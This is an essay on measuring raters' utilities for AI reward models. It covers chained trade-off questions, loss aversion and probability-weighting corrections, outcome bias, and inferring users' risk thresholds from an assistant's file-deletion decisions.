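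For some tasks, the response contains something to count, such as mistakes in a transcript, so the rater doesn't have to weigh a text against her time. But mistakes come in whole numbers and can't go below zero, and a wrong name may matter more than ten missing commas.

Developers could also write a set of responses ranked by quality, such as 20 summaries of a document that cover from one to 20 of its main points. The rater would pick the summary that makes two gambles equally good. Her true answer will usually fall between two summaries, and in a chain of questions this rounding affects every later step. Raters would also have to read a lot, and the approach fails if they disagree about the ranking, perhaps because some prefer a short summary.

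If the developer only needs to know which of two improvements is larger, fixed texts are enough. Köbberling and Wakker show that two pairs of equally good gambles can establish that two steps are equal, without a chain. In their example, someone is indifferent between two bets on an election. One pays $310 if a candidate wins and nothing otherwise, and the other pays $200 if that candidate wins and $100 otherwise. She is still indifferent when the $310 is raised to $520 and the $200 to $400. The increases from $200 to $310 and from $400 to $520 each make up for giving up the same $100 if the candidate doesn't win, so they are worth the same to her.

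With letters, the developer can replace the indifferences with ordinary choices. Put the letters on heads and either 0 or 10 minutes on tails. Suppose the rater makes these choices:

- She prefers the plain letter or 0 minutes to the curt letter or 10 minutes.
- She prefers the plain letter or 10 minutes to the warm letter or 0 minutes.

She gives up the 10 minutes to improve a curt letter but not to improve a plain one, so the step from curt to plain is the larger of the two. This holds whatever weight she gives to heads, as long as she would rather have any of the letters than save 10 minutes. If she had made the same choice both times, the developer would have to try again with a different amount of time. This version seems the most practical for AI feedback, because raters only have to choose and nobody has to write intermediate responses.

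Köbberling and Wakker describe an experiment by Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker in which utilities from trade-off questions agreed well with people's direct judgments of how strongly they preferred one outcome to another. If the same is true of AI responses, a developer could mostly ask people directly which of two improvements is bigger, and use gambles to check a sample of the answers.

### Losses and unknown chances

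An assistant can also waste its user's time. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv (2007), in *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory*, explain that measuring loss aversion requires putting gains and losses on one scale. An ordinary chain can't do this, because prospect theory may weight the probability of a loss differently from that of a gain. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013), in *Source-Dependence of Utility and Loss Aversion*, solve the problem with three linking questions. With minutes, a rater's answers might be:

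1. An even chance of saving 95 minutes or wasting 44 is as good as no change.
2. An even chance of saving 95 minutes or nothing is as good as saving 40 for sure.
3. An even chance of wasting 44 minutes or nothing is as good as wasting 20 for sure.

The first answer implies that the weighted values of the gain and the loss cancel exactly. The other two answers give sure amounts with those same values, 40 minutes saved and 20 minutes wasted. These amounts therefore have equal and opposite utilities, so a wasted minute counts about twice as much as a saved one. The developer can then build one chain upwards from 40 minutes saved and another downwards from 20 minutes wasted, with utility steps of the same size in both.

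Abdellaoui and colleagues tested this on 75 economics students in Rotterdam and analysed the answers of 72. The gains and losses were imaginary and ran to thousands of euros. Losses typically counted about twice as much as gains, with medians from 1.86 to 2.48 depending on the definition and the type of gamble. In the most common pattern, shown by about 30 students, each extra euro gained or lost mattered less than the one before. For losses, Fennema and van Assen had also found this pattern more often than its opposite. If raters feel the same way about mistakes, the tenth error in a transcript will bother them less than the first.

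The students answered every question twice, once about an urn with five red and five black balls and once about an urn with an unknown mixture. They were more cautious with the unknown urn. For an even chance of winning €2,000, the median student would risk losing at most €750 with the known urn and €612.50 with the unknown one. Yet loss aversion and the curve for losses didn't differ significantly between the urns, and the curve for gains differed only slightly. The published version, *Measuring Loss Aversion under Ambiguity* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2016), concludes that utility was the same for both.

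A developer can therefore replace the coin with a real event, such as whether a website is still online when the assistant needs it. Wakker and Deneffe add that even a word like "probably" works. Raters may understand the word differently from one another, as long as each rater gives it the same meaning in every question.

### Errors, incentives and extra questions

Each answer in a chain becomes part of the next question, so a mistake affects everything after it. Wakker and Deneffe estimated that the ninth value would have about three times the error of the first if the errors were independent. Blavatskyy (2006), in *Error Propagation in the Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, showed that this changes once the ends of the chain are set at 0 and 1. In a chain of $n$ steps, the variance of the utility at point $i$ is then proportional to

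$$i\left(1-\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

which is largest in the middle. With four steps it is 0.75, 1 and 0.75 for the three inner points, so the least certain value in the rater's table is the one for 65 minutes.

Blavatskyy recommends using a short chain to find the probability that a person weights as one half, then using that probability to elicit a series of certainty equivalents. If all the formats are equally prone to error, his formulas imply that this procedure is better for curves above a minimum length, which ranges from 11 to 64 points depending on the weight of the probability in the original chain. Earlier studies used only four to six steps, so a developer who wants a short curve can keep to the simple chain. Abdellaoui and colleagues also simulated the effect of errors on their own results and found it negligible. Their students made the same choice only 63.7% of the time when a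 question was repeated, but they were nearly indifferent between the options in these questions. When the researchers measured one whole point again, the two sets of answers had a rank correlation above 0.9.

A rater who lazily adds the same number of minutes each time may do more damage than one who answers at random, because her utility will look like a straight line. In Wakker and Deneffe's experiments, 16 of 81 people answered in equal steps, though some of those answers may have reflected real preferences. Abdellaoui and colleagues found little sign of this habit. They narrowed each amount down with three choices and then let the student set it with a slider, rather than asking for it directly.

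Chained questions also give raters a reason to lie when the outcomes are real. The rater's true answer to the first question is 45, but if she says 60, her next question will offer 60 minutes on heads instead of 45. If the developer then carries out one of her choices, she stands to save more time. She can exploit this only if she realizes that her answers feed into later questions, and mixing in unrelated questions makes this harder to notice. Fixing all the gambles in advance removes the incentive, which is another advantage of the simple choices between letters.

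The method also takes more work than a standard gamble. A chain needs one more match than the number of utilities it measures, and each match compares two gambles instead of a gamble and a sure outcome. Placing the plain letter between the other two took two matches, plus four for the time curve, while a standard gamble would have needed one. The students in Abdellaoui and colleagues' study took about a minute per match to compare sums of money, which are much quicker to read than letters. Wakker and Deneffe expect the questions to become easier with practice, because the reference outcomes stay the same. Still, a developer would probably use full chains with only a small group of raters.

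## Correcting utilities for probability weighting and loss aversion

A developer can ask everyone else ordinary standard gambles and correct the answers afterwards. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) proposes a way to do this. The developer first uses prospect theory, which describes how people answer questions about gambles, to infer the utility behind each answer. The developer then chooses a policy using the true probabilities and expected utility, a theory of how people ought to decide.

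This division suits reward models because training already averages rewards using their actual probabilities. If a rater exaggerates a 10% risk and the developer doesn't correct her answer, the exaggeration becomes part of the reward for the response and affects every policy that gives that response. Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend the correction when nobody can go through the answers with the person and resolve the biases together, which will usually be the case with thousands of raters.

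### From a stated chance to a utility

Suppose a rater says that the cautious response B is as good as a 90% chance of the best response, A, and a 10% chance of the worst, C. Under expected utility, B is worth 0.90.

Start with probability weighting alone. If she weights a 90% chance as $w(0.9)$ and sees every response as a gain, the gamble is worth $w(0.9) \times 1 + [1-w(0.9)] \times 0$. So for any answer $p$,

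$$u(B) = w(p)$$

With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, $w(0.9)$ is 0.71.

Loss aversion depends on what she compares the outcomes with. In a standard gamble she can have B for certain, so Bleichrodt and colleagues assume that B is her reference point. Getting A is then a gain of $1-u(B)$, and getting C is a loss of $u(B)$. She is indifferent when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

$$w^+(p)\,[1-u(B)] = \lambda\, w^-(1-p)\,u(B)$$

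Here $w^+$ and $w^-$ are the weights for gains and losses, and $\lambda$ is how many times more a loss counts than an equal gain. Solving for B's utility gives

$$u(B) = \frac{w^+(p)}{w^+(p) + \lambda\, w^-(1-p)}$$

For an answer of 90%, the gain has a weight of 0.712 and the 10% chance of a loss has a weight of 0.170. With $\lambda$ at 2.25, B's utility is 0.712/(0.712 + 2.25 × 0.170), or 0.65.

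Giving A 80% of the time and C 20% of the time has an expected utility of 0.8. Always giving B is better than this mixture if we use B's raw utility of 0.90, but worse if we use its corrected utility of 0.65, or the 0.71 we get by correcting for probability weighting alone.

High answers change a great deal, but very low ones barely change once the correction includes loss aversion:

| Stated chance of A | 10% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
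|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility, corrected for weighting | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Utility, corrected for weighting and loss aversion | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

The correction also magnifies small errors near the top of the scale. Answers of 95% and 99% are 0.04 apart before the full correction and 0.15 apart after it, so the developer will be unsure what utility to assign to any response that is almost as good as the best one.

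### Evidence from health research

Nearly all the tests of this correction come from health economics, where researchers place medical conditions on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health. Different methods give different values for the same condition. If prospect theory explains the differences, the correction should remove them.

In their 2001 experiment, Bleichrodt and colleagues compared standard gambles with certainty equivalents, using answers from 48 people. The two methods disagreed systematically before the correction but not after it. This is encouraging because the correction used Tversky and Kahneman's constants, which came from other people's choices among sums of money.

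The constants did less well when Bleichrodt and colleagues compared five methods, in the experiment with economics students mentioned earlier. They recruited 65 students at the University of Murcia, who attended five sessions at least a week apart. With two health conditions and three lengths of life, there were 60 comparisons between pairs of methods:

| How the researchers converted answers into utilities | Significant differences, out of 60 |
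|---|---|
| Expected utility, with no correction | 44 |
| Prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's constants | 33 |
| Prospect theory with parameters fitted to the students | 15 |

The last figure flatters prospect theory, because the researchers chose the parameters that brought the methods as close together as possible.

Tversky and Kahneman's constants did worst with the lottery equivalent. They raise that method's median utility from the 0.49 reported earlier to 0.70 and lower the standard gamble's from 0.68 to 0.40. The lottery equivalent then gives the higher utility, and the gap between the methods grows from 0.19 to 0.30. The median answer to the lottery equivalent was a 17% chance, and these students probably exaggerated chances of that size much less than Tversky and Kahneman's participants did.

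The two methods in which both options were gambles gave similar results without correction, at least if every year of life counts equally. A developer might therefore do better to use the lottery equivalent and skip the correction, even though raters find the question harder.

Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured each person's weighting and loss aversion instead of borrowing constants. They analysed 97 students in Rotterdam, who valued three fairly mild conditions in two ways. One was the standard gamble. The other was the time trade-off, which asks how many years in full health are as good as, here, 20 years with the condition. The time trade-off involves no probabilities, so weighting can't distort it, but loss aversion can, because people give up years of life. The average values were:

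| Condition | Standard gamble, raw | Time trade-off, raw | Standard gamble, corrected | Time trade-off, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Middle | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Most severe | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

The raw differences were all significant and the corrected ones were not. Probability weighting and loss aversion contributed about equally to the drop in standard gamble utilities. For the mildest condition, correcting only for weighting gave a utility of 0.64, and correcting only for loss aversion gave 0.63.

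The result depended on letting each student's probability weighting take any shape. When Lipman and colleagues instead used Tversky and Kahneman's formula, with its parameter fitted to the students' answers, the gaps between the methods stayed at about 0.1. A developer therefore can't rely on the formula just because its parameter was fitted to the people being studied.

Oliver (2003), in *The internal consistency of the standard gamble*, checked whether the standard gamble agrees with itself. Thirty people, mostly students, valued living another 10, 20 or 30 healthy years on a scale from immediate death to 40 more years. They then valued the same lifespans in gambles with different outcomes, such as a worst outcome of 10 years instead of death. After allowing for the change of scale, each lifespan should have the same value as before. Oliver made seven comparisons:

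| Correction | Significant differences, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Weighting only | 5 |
| Loss aversion only | 1 |
| Weighting and loss aversion | 3 |

Oliver suggests that weights estimated from choices about money may not suit decisions about length of life, or that weighting may not bias the standard gamble at all. With 30 people, the test could easily have missed some differences, so the evidence that the loss-aversion correction works is tentative. For our rater, that correction would give a utility of 0.9/(0.9 + 2.25 × 0.1), which is exactly 0.80. The developer would then have no reason to prefer either policy.

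### Whether agreement is enough

Two methods can produce similar values that are both wrong. Lipman and colleagues used the same estimate of each student's loss aversion to correct both the standard gamble and the time trade-off, so if that estimate was too high, both corrected values were too low.

The corrected utilities may well have been too low. The mildest condition involved slight problems with walking and everyday activities. Its corrected value was about 0.5, which implies that a year with these problems is worth about half a healthy year. The standard Dutch value, from a nationally representative survey, is 0.88. Part of the difference comes from the sample and the procedure, since even the raw time trade-off gave only 0.67. But the correction moved the students' value further from the national figure, and Lipman and colleagues acknowledge that the low values need more research.

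Another way to test a correction is to see whether people would make it themselves. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, interviewed 150 members of the Dutch public about six conditions. The interviewer showed each person the values their answers implied, explained how health services use such values, and let them adjust each value with a slider. Depending on the condition, 38–69% of people left the value unchanged. When people changed it, they lowered it more often than they raised it, and most changes were in the direction the correction predicted.

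The correction usually lowered values more than people's own revisions did. One condition had an average value of 0.80 at first, 0.76 after people revised their answers, and 0.70 after the researchers corrected the original answers for loss aversion and for how people value later years. Lipman and colleagues say that the method may overcorrect, but also that people may have adjusted too little because they started from the number on the screen. Either way, the study supports correcting downwards more strongly than it supports any particular size of correction. It also provides no evidence about probability weighting, because the time trade-off doesn't involve probabilities.

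### What the rater compares with

The corrected value depends heavily on the assumption that B is the reference point. A rater who is used to excellent answers from AI may take A for granted and see both B and C as losses. Every outcome then falls short of the reference point, so $\lambda$ cancels out and B's utility is $1-w^-(1-p)$. With the same answer of 90% and the same constants, the three possible reference points give:

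| Reference point | Utility of B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| C, so both A and B are gains | 0.71 | The mixture |
| B, so A is a gain and C a loss | 0.65 | The mixture |
| A, so both B and C are losses | 0.83 | Always B |

Earlier research cited by Lipman and colleagues suggests that people usually judge gains and losses against the outcome that stays fixed while the question changes, which is B in a standard gamble. But some of that research also found people comparing with full health, the equivalent of A. Oliver suspects that some of his young participants saw even 40 more years as a loss because they expected to live longer.

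The developer could try to set the reference point in the question, for instance by saying that the assistant normally gives answers like B. When Lipman and colleagues measured loss aversion, they similarly told students to treat living to 70 in good health as their starting point. It would still be worth asking a few raters to explain their choices aloud, to check whether they compared the other responses with B.

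Careful wording probably won't fully remove loss aversion. *Testing the internal consistency of the standard gamble in 'success' and 'failure' frames* reports that people gave higher values when the question described a treatment by its chance of failure rather than its chance of success, but the values were equally inconsistent under both wordings. This is possibly because being offered a sure outcome and then a gamble makes the bad result feel like a loss, however it is described.

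### One correction for everyone, or one for each rater

People differ greatly in loss aversion. In the 2019 experiment the median student counted losses twice as heavily as gains, but the middle half of the students ranged from 1.00 to 3.52, and 13% gave gains more weight than losses. Suppose three raters all answer 90% and all have those students' median weights, which are much closer to the true probabilities than Tversky and Kahneman's:

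| Rater's loss aversion | Corrected utility of B |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 2.00 | 0.77 |
| 3.52 | 0.65 |

A developer who used the median for everyone would assign all three raters a value of 0.77 and choose the mixture, even though the first rater is better off with B. But the first and third values average 0.76, so a common correction may be accurate enough if the developer only needs an average across raters. The source of the constants matters more, since Tversky and Kahneman's constants give the rater with typical loss aversion a value of 0.65 instead of 0.77.

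Researchers also disagree about whether loss aversion applies to small stakes, which most chatbot responses have. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, argue that it does. They say that the studies finding no loss aversion at small stakes defined it by people's behaviour, and so may have confused it with probability weighting and with diminishing sensitivity to larger gains and losses. Their defence concerns prospect theory in general, so a developer who accepts it still needs to estimate loss aversion for chatbot responses.

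To correct each rater's utilities separately, the developer has to measure that rater's probability weights. Van de Kuilen and Wakker's method starts with three outcomes equally spaced in utility, such as the 30, 65 and 120 minutes saved from the trade-off questions. The rater says what chance of saving 120 minutes, with 30 otherwise, is as good as saving 65 for sure. That chance has a weight of one half, because 65 minutes is halfway in utility between 30 and 120. For a rater who fits Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, the chance is about 65%. The developer uses similar questions to find the chances with weights of a quarter and three quarters, about 18% and 93% for this rater, and can then draw straight lines between the points. This gives a weight of 0.73 for a 90% chance, close to the 0.71 from Tversky and Kahneman's formula, without assuming the formula.

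That covers only gains. The developer would also need the weights for losses and the rater's loss aversion. Lipman and colleagues measured all of this and valued the conditions in sessions of about 55 minutes. The developer would also have to assume that weights measured with minutes apply to medical answers.

Individual measurements also contain more error than group averages. In the same experiment, 29 of the 97 students at least once gave a worse condition a higher value than a better one. In the Dutch interviews, correcting the values for the worst condition raised their standard deviation from 0.42 to 1.28, even under the milder of two assumptions about the reference point. Unless the developer wants to personalise the model, it seems better to measure a sample of raters carefully and apply their median to similar raters. A statistical model can also estimate the weights and the rewards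 together.

### Whether the rater would accept the correction

Our rater needs a 90% chance of A before she will give up B. The mixture offers only 80%, so she would turn it down if the developer offered it to her. The corrected utility still leads the developer to choose the mixture for her.

A defender of the correction can reply that this refusal conflicts with her other preferences. Suppose Tversky and Kahneman's constants describe her and her true utility for B is 0.65. Given a choice between a 50% chance of B and a 40% chance of A, with C otherwise, she would choose the chance of A. This is the common-ratio effect again, and any policy chosen by expected utility has to go against one of her two choices.

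Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that the choices in the Allais paradox together violate expected utility theory, but the theory doesn't identify which choice is the mistake. They give a simpler example from an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Loss aversion explains the difference, but it doesn't determine whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

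Infante and colleagues call the general practice of correcting choices "preference purification". They argue that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that economists assume this agent exists without describing how it thinks. *The econ within or the econ above* defends the practice by separating procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. If purified preferences only have to be structurally rational, the practice doesn't require an inner agent who reasons perfectly. This answers the psychological objection, but the rater could make her attitudes fit together by giving up either of her conflicting choices, so the developer still needs a reason to favour one.

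The reason for correcting utilities may differ between probability weighting and loss aversion. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing. A rater who treats a 10% risk as 17% because she has misjudged the number looks to be making a similar mistake, and she would probably want the developer to use the real number. If she understands the number but minds the risk more than expected utility allows, correcting her answer overrides an attitude she may be happy with.

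The best argument for correcting for loss aversion is that the loss may exist only in the question. The rater starts with B and would have to give it up to take the gamble. A user who asks a chatbot about painkillers never had B, so she won't experience getting C as losing B. However, the rater may have refused the gamble because she thinks an assistant with a safe answer available shouldn't take chances with someone's health. That principle applies equally when the model is in use, and the correction would remove its effect along with that of loss aversion.

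The developer has to settle this only when the mixture's chance of A is between 65% and 90%. Below that range, always giving B beats the mixture on both the raw and corrected utilities, and above it, the mixture wins on both. Within the range, the developer could show a sample of raters their two conflicting choices, with the chances drawn as tickets, and ask which one they would rather change. If most of them kept the refusal after seeing the conflict, the developer would have good reason to leave the caution in.

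## Asking about agent actions with uncertain outcomes

An AI agent usually can't be sure how its actions will turn out, so each action is already a gamble. Suppose an assistant is clearing space on a user's computer and finds a folder that looks like a leftover copy. If it is one, deleting it frees some space. If it isn't, the user loses an afternoon's work. A developer can ask a rater about this action in three ways:

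| What the rater sees | Sample question | What her answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| One finished run | The assistant deleted the folder and nothing was lost. How good was that? | How she values this result, which is partly luck |
| The action with stated odds | There is a 97% chance that the folder is a leftover and a 3% chance that it holds the only copy of an afternoon's work. Should the assistant delete it? | Her values and her attitude to risk |
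| The action as known at the time | The folder's name is "old exports" and nobody has opened it for 14 months. Should the assistant delete it? | Her values, her attitude to risk and her own guess at the odds |

The second question is an ordinary gamble, so it has the same weighting and display problems as gambles over responses. Raters don't have to deal with percentages in the other two, but luck and their own guesses affect their answers.

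### Luck in a single run

Suppose the assistant deletes 100 folders like this one, and 97 turn out to be leftovers. Raters compare each finished run with one in which the assistant left the folder alone, and pick whichever ended better. Deletion wins 97 times out of 100, so Bradley-Terry training sets its reward ln(97/3), or about 3.5, above the reward for leaving the folder alone. A reward model has to score the action before anyone knows the result, but the gap would be the same whether the other three users lost a shopping list or a thesis, because these comparisons record only how often deletion ends better.

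If raters score how good each result is, luck averages out over enough runs. Suppose they score a successful deletion 1, a lost afternoon −50, and leaving the folder alone 0. The 100 deletions, with 97 successes and 3 lost afternoons, then total 97 − 150 = −53, so the assistant should leave such folders alone. But this works only if the bad outcome is common enough to appear in the runs.

A developer could instead ask raters to judge the decision and disregard the result, but people find this hard. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to give a 55-year-old man a bypass operation. The operation would relieve his chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students gave the decision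 an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the stated odds were the same.

Across seven such pairs, the successful version scored 0.70 higher on average. Students rated it higher in 44% of comparisons and lower in 9%. Because each student saw both versions, many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller.

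In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass cases with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. Participants had to answer a question about the 8% risk correctly before rating anything. Ratings after success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 for the same cases in the original study. Even among people who said that outcomes shouldn't count, the difference was 0.64, though with a wide margin of error. Telling raters to ignore the result is therefore unlikely to be enough, so it is safer to end the log at the moment the agent acts.

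The log also needs to include whatever the agent knew. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decider knew. If a rater can't see why the assistant deleted a folder and someone's work was lost, the rater has reason to suspect that the assistant ignored a warning. Outcomes are also evidence about the odds in similar cases, so a developer can use the 100 finished runs to estimate the 97% and put that figure in the question.

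### The rater's own odds

If a question states no probabilities, the rater has to estimate them. Suppose Maya wants the assistant to delete a folder only if it is at least 95% likely to be a leftover, while Tom is content with 90%. From the name and date, Maya guesses that this folder is 98% likely to be a leftover, and Tom guesses 85%. Maya approves the deletion and Tom refuses it. A developer who assumed that they had made the same estimate would wrongly conclude that Tom is more cautious, although he accepts a 10% risk of deleting a folder that is still needed and Maya accepts only 5%.

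To avoid this mistake, the developer can state the odds, or ask each rater for her estimate as well as her decision. Asking for the estimate is better when the rater has information the agent lacks. The folder's owner may remember exactly what is in it, and the assistant should try to find out.

In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) asked 1,638 participants across two studies about self-driving cars with the odds known, with the odds unknown, and after someone had been harmed. They report that participants preferred default actions whether or not the odds were known. Raters may similarly prefer leaving a folder alone because they regard it as the default, and a developer could easily mistake this preference for a strong dislike of losing files.

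### What a threshold reveals

Once the odds are known, yes-or-no decisions can be very informative. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) analysed a person who sees some evidence and must decide whether to act, without knowing which choice will turn out to be right. Acting wrongly has a loss of $c$, wrongly failing to act has a loss of $1-c$, and a correct decision has a loss of zero. The two losses can be scaled to add up to 1 because only their ratio affects what the person should do. Laidlaw and Russell prove that any set of losses for the four possible results can be reduced to the single number $c$, provided that being right is always better than being wrong.

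Let $q$ be the probability that acting is right. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-q)c$, and not acting has an expected cost of $q(1-c)$. Acting is at least as good when

$$(1-q)\,c \le q\,(1-c) \iff q \ge c$$

So the person should act whenever the chance of being right is at least $c$, and we can find $c$ from the point at which she changes her mind. If a rater lets the assistant delete a folder only when it is at least 95% likely to be right, $c$ is 0.95, and she is treating a wrong deletion as 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as bad as a missed one. At 95%, the assistant would make 19 correct deletions for every wrong one, and the one loss would cancel out the 19 benefits.

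| Lowest chance of being right that she accepts | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong action, relative to a missed one | 1 | 4 | 9 | 19 | 99 | 999 |

If leaving the folder alone is worth the same to her whatever is in it, this is a standard gamble and has the same weaknesses. Her $c$ is the utility of leaving the folder alone, on a scale from 0 for a wrong deletion to 1 for a right one. Laidlaw and Russell assume that people maximize expected utility. If we instead correct for probability weighting with Tversky and Kahneman's constants, a threshold of 95% becomes a utility of only 0.79, which makes a wrong deletion less than four times as bad as a missed one.

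Clear-cut cases provide no information about $c$. People who disagree about liberty and public health would still agree not to quarantine a traveller whose perfectly accurate test for a dangerous disease was negative, but they would disagree about a traveller with some symptoms and no test. Similarly, if the assistant deletes only empty folders and spares only folders the user opened this morning, $q$ is always 1 or 0, and the user's approvals are consistent with every value of $c$ between 0 and 1. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can reliably estimate $c$ from such decisions, however many there are.

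When cases are uncertain, the number of decisions $m$ that a developer has to observe is at most

$$m = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable error in $c$, and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of a larger error. The term $p_c$ is the density of cases near the person's threshold, meaning the share of cases in a narrow band around it divided by the band's width. If $q$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, $p_c$ is 1.

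Her threshold must be between the highest $q$ at which she refused and the lowest at which she agreed, so the developer needs at least one case in each of two bands, which extend $\epsilon$ below and $\epsilon$ above the threshold. A random case falls in a given band with probability $p_c\epsilon$, so the chance that all $m$ cases miss that band is at most $e^{-mp_c\epsilon}$. Doubling this bound covers both bands, and setting the result equal to $\delta$ gives the formula.

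For an error of at most 0.02 with 95% confidence, the numbers are:

| Cases the developer observes | $p_c$ | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0% to 100% likely to be right | 1 | 185 |
| A tenth as many near the threshold | 0.1 | 1,845 |
| Evenly spread from 80% to 100% | 5 | 37 |

Halving the acceptable error doubles these figures, and Laidlaw and Russell show that no method can improve on them by more than a constant factor. Even an error of 0.02 is large for someone with a high threshold. If all we know is that $c$ is between 0.93 and 0.97, a wrong deletion could be anywhere from 13 to 32 times as bad as a missed one.

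A developer who can choose the odds in each question can find the threshold by bisection, which takes far fewer answers. The formula matters more when the developer only observes the user's decisions, for instance when an assistant asks permission to delete something and the user clicks "allow" or "deny". Such decisions are easy to collect and concern real files. Laidlaw and Russell add that people may misjudge choices described in the abstract. But the developer must still know $q$ for every folder. The formula also assumes that the user never makes a mistake, and one careless click can leave no threshold that fits all her answers.

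Users may also ignore some of the evidence. If the developer knows that a user looks only at a folder's name, the developer can calculate $q$ from the name alone and use the same formula. If the developer doesn't know what the user ignores, the guarantee requires further assumptions, and the number of decisions needed can grow with $1/\epsilon^2$. Laidlaw and Russell also allow $c$ to differ between categories of case, so a developer could find out whether someone is more protective of photographs than of old installers.

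### Judging the result or the decision

Agents often take many steps, and raters then compare stretches of behaviour. The usual assumption is that they prefer the stretch with the higher return, meaning the total reward the agent collected along the way. By this standard, buying a lottery ticket was a good idea if it won. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people judge by regret instead, which is how much the agent's choices gave up compared with the best choices available:

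$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

$V^*(s_t)$ is the highest expected total reward from the agent's situation at step $t$. $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected total if the agent takes the action it took and then does as well as possible. Both are averages over what might happen, so deleting our folder has the same regret whether or not the folder turns out to be a leftover. If raters judge by regret, we can learn from their comparisons which action is better, which we can't learn from a ranking of outcomes. But the raters must already know which action is best, so they have to weigh the odds and the stakes themselves.

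To see which standard people use, the researchers taught online workers to steer a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move lost a small amount. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 workers. The regret model typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 57% (an average loss of 0.57), compared with 54% for the return model (0.62) and 50% for random guessing (0.69). The regret model fit better, but neither model predicted individual choices well. With training sets of about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often. With larger sets, both models did well.

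The result suggests that people care about the situation a stretch of behaviour leaves the agent in, as well as the points it has collected. For example, they would probably mark down a van that had lost no points yet but was about to hit a sheep. But the van always went where the worker steered it, so nothing in this task depended on luck. The result therefore doesn't show that people would forgive a good decision that ended badly, and Baron and Hershey's students often didn't forgive such decisions.

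In a 2026 follow-up, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make raters follow whichever standard the training algorithm assumes. Showing raters each path's return or regret shifted their choices towards that measure, but a developer would already need to know the reward to do this. Teaching raters to calculate one of the measures also worked, with ten people in each group. Only the training on return carried over to a new game, possibly because regret is tiring to calculate.

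They also tried changing only the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people slightly towards return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect.

One experiment did involve chance, because the researchers added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. Taking a tunnel was worth the risk when the van was far from its destination, but not when it was close. Neither of the two reworded questions significantly shifted people towards the standard it was meant to encourage. A question about which path people would prefer to start with did move them towards the regret standard, although the researchers had designed it for a different measure. With ten people per group, the experiment could have missed a useful effect, but it gives developers little reason to rely on wording to keep luck out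 of people's judgments when they could more simply end the log before the result.

Training raters has another drawback. Raters who have learned to compare actions by their expected points will tend to give answers that fit expected utility, so their answers are poor evidence that people follow it without training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of judgment, because each contains different information. A developer could ask some raters which result they would rather have, and others which decision was better given the information the assistant had.

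### Whose attitude to risk

Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of Nate and Kate, who are each planning a dinner. Both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one, and both have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable one. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books the mediocre restaurant. An assistant told only how much they like each restaurant would make the same choice for both.

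Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities already include Kate's caution. If failing to get a table is 0 and the fashionable restaurant is 1, her choice puts the mediocre restaurant above 0.5. Clatterbuck and colleagues instead separate how much people value an outcome from how they feel about risk. The distinction matters if the developer measured values by asking for prices, because those prices can leave out Kate's caution.

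Whether an agent should share Kate's caution depends on whether it is her proxy, like an assistant that sends emails in her name, or a tool that only has to get good results. One way to decide is to ask whether people care about risk for its own sake. Suppose a cautious client learns that her financial adviser staked her retirement savings on a reckless bet and won. If she is cautious only so that she ends up with enough money, she has lost nothing, but if she minds having her savings put at risk, the bet went against what she values, even though it made her richer.

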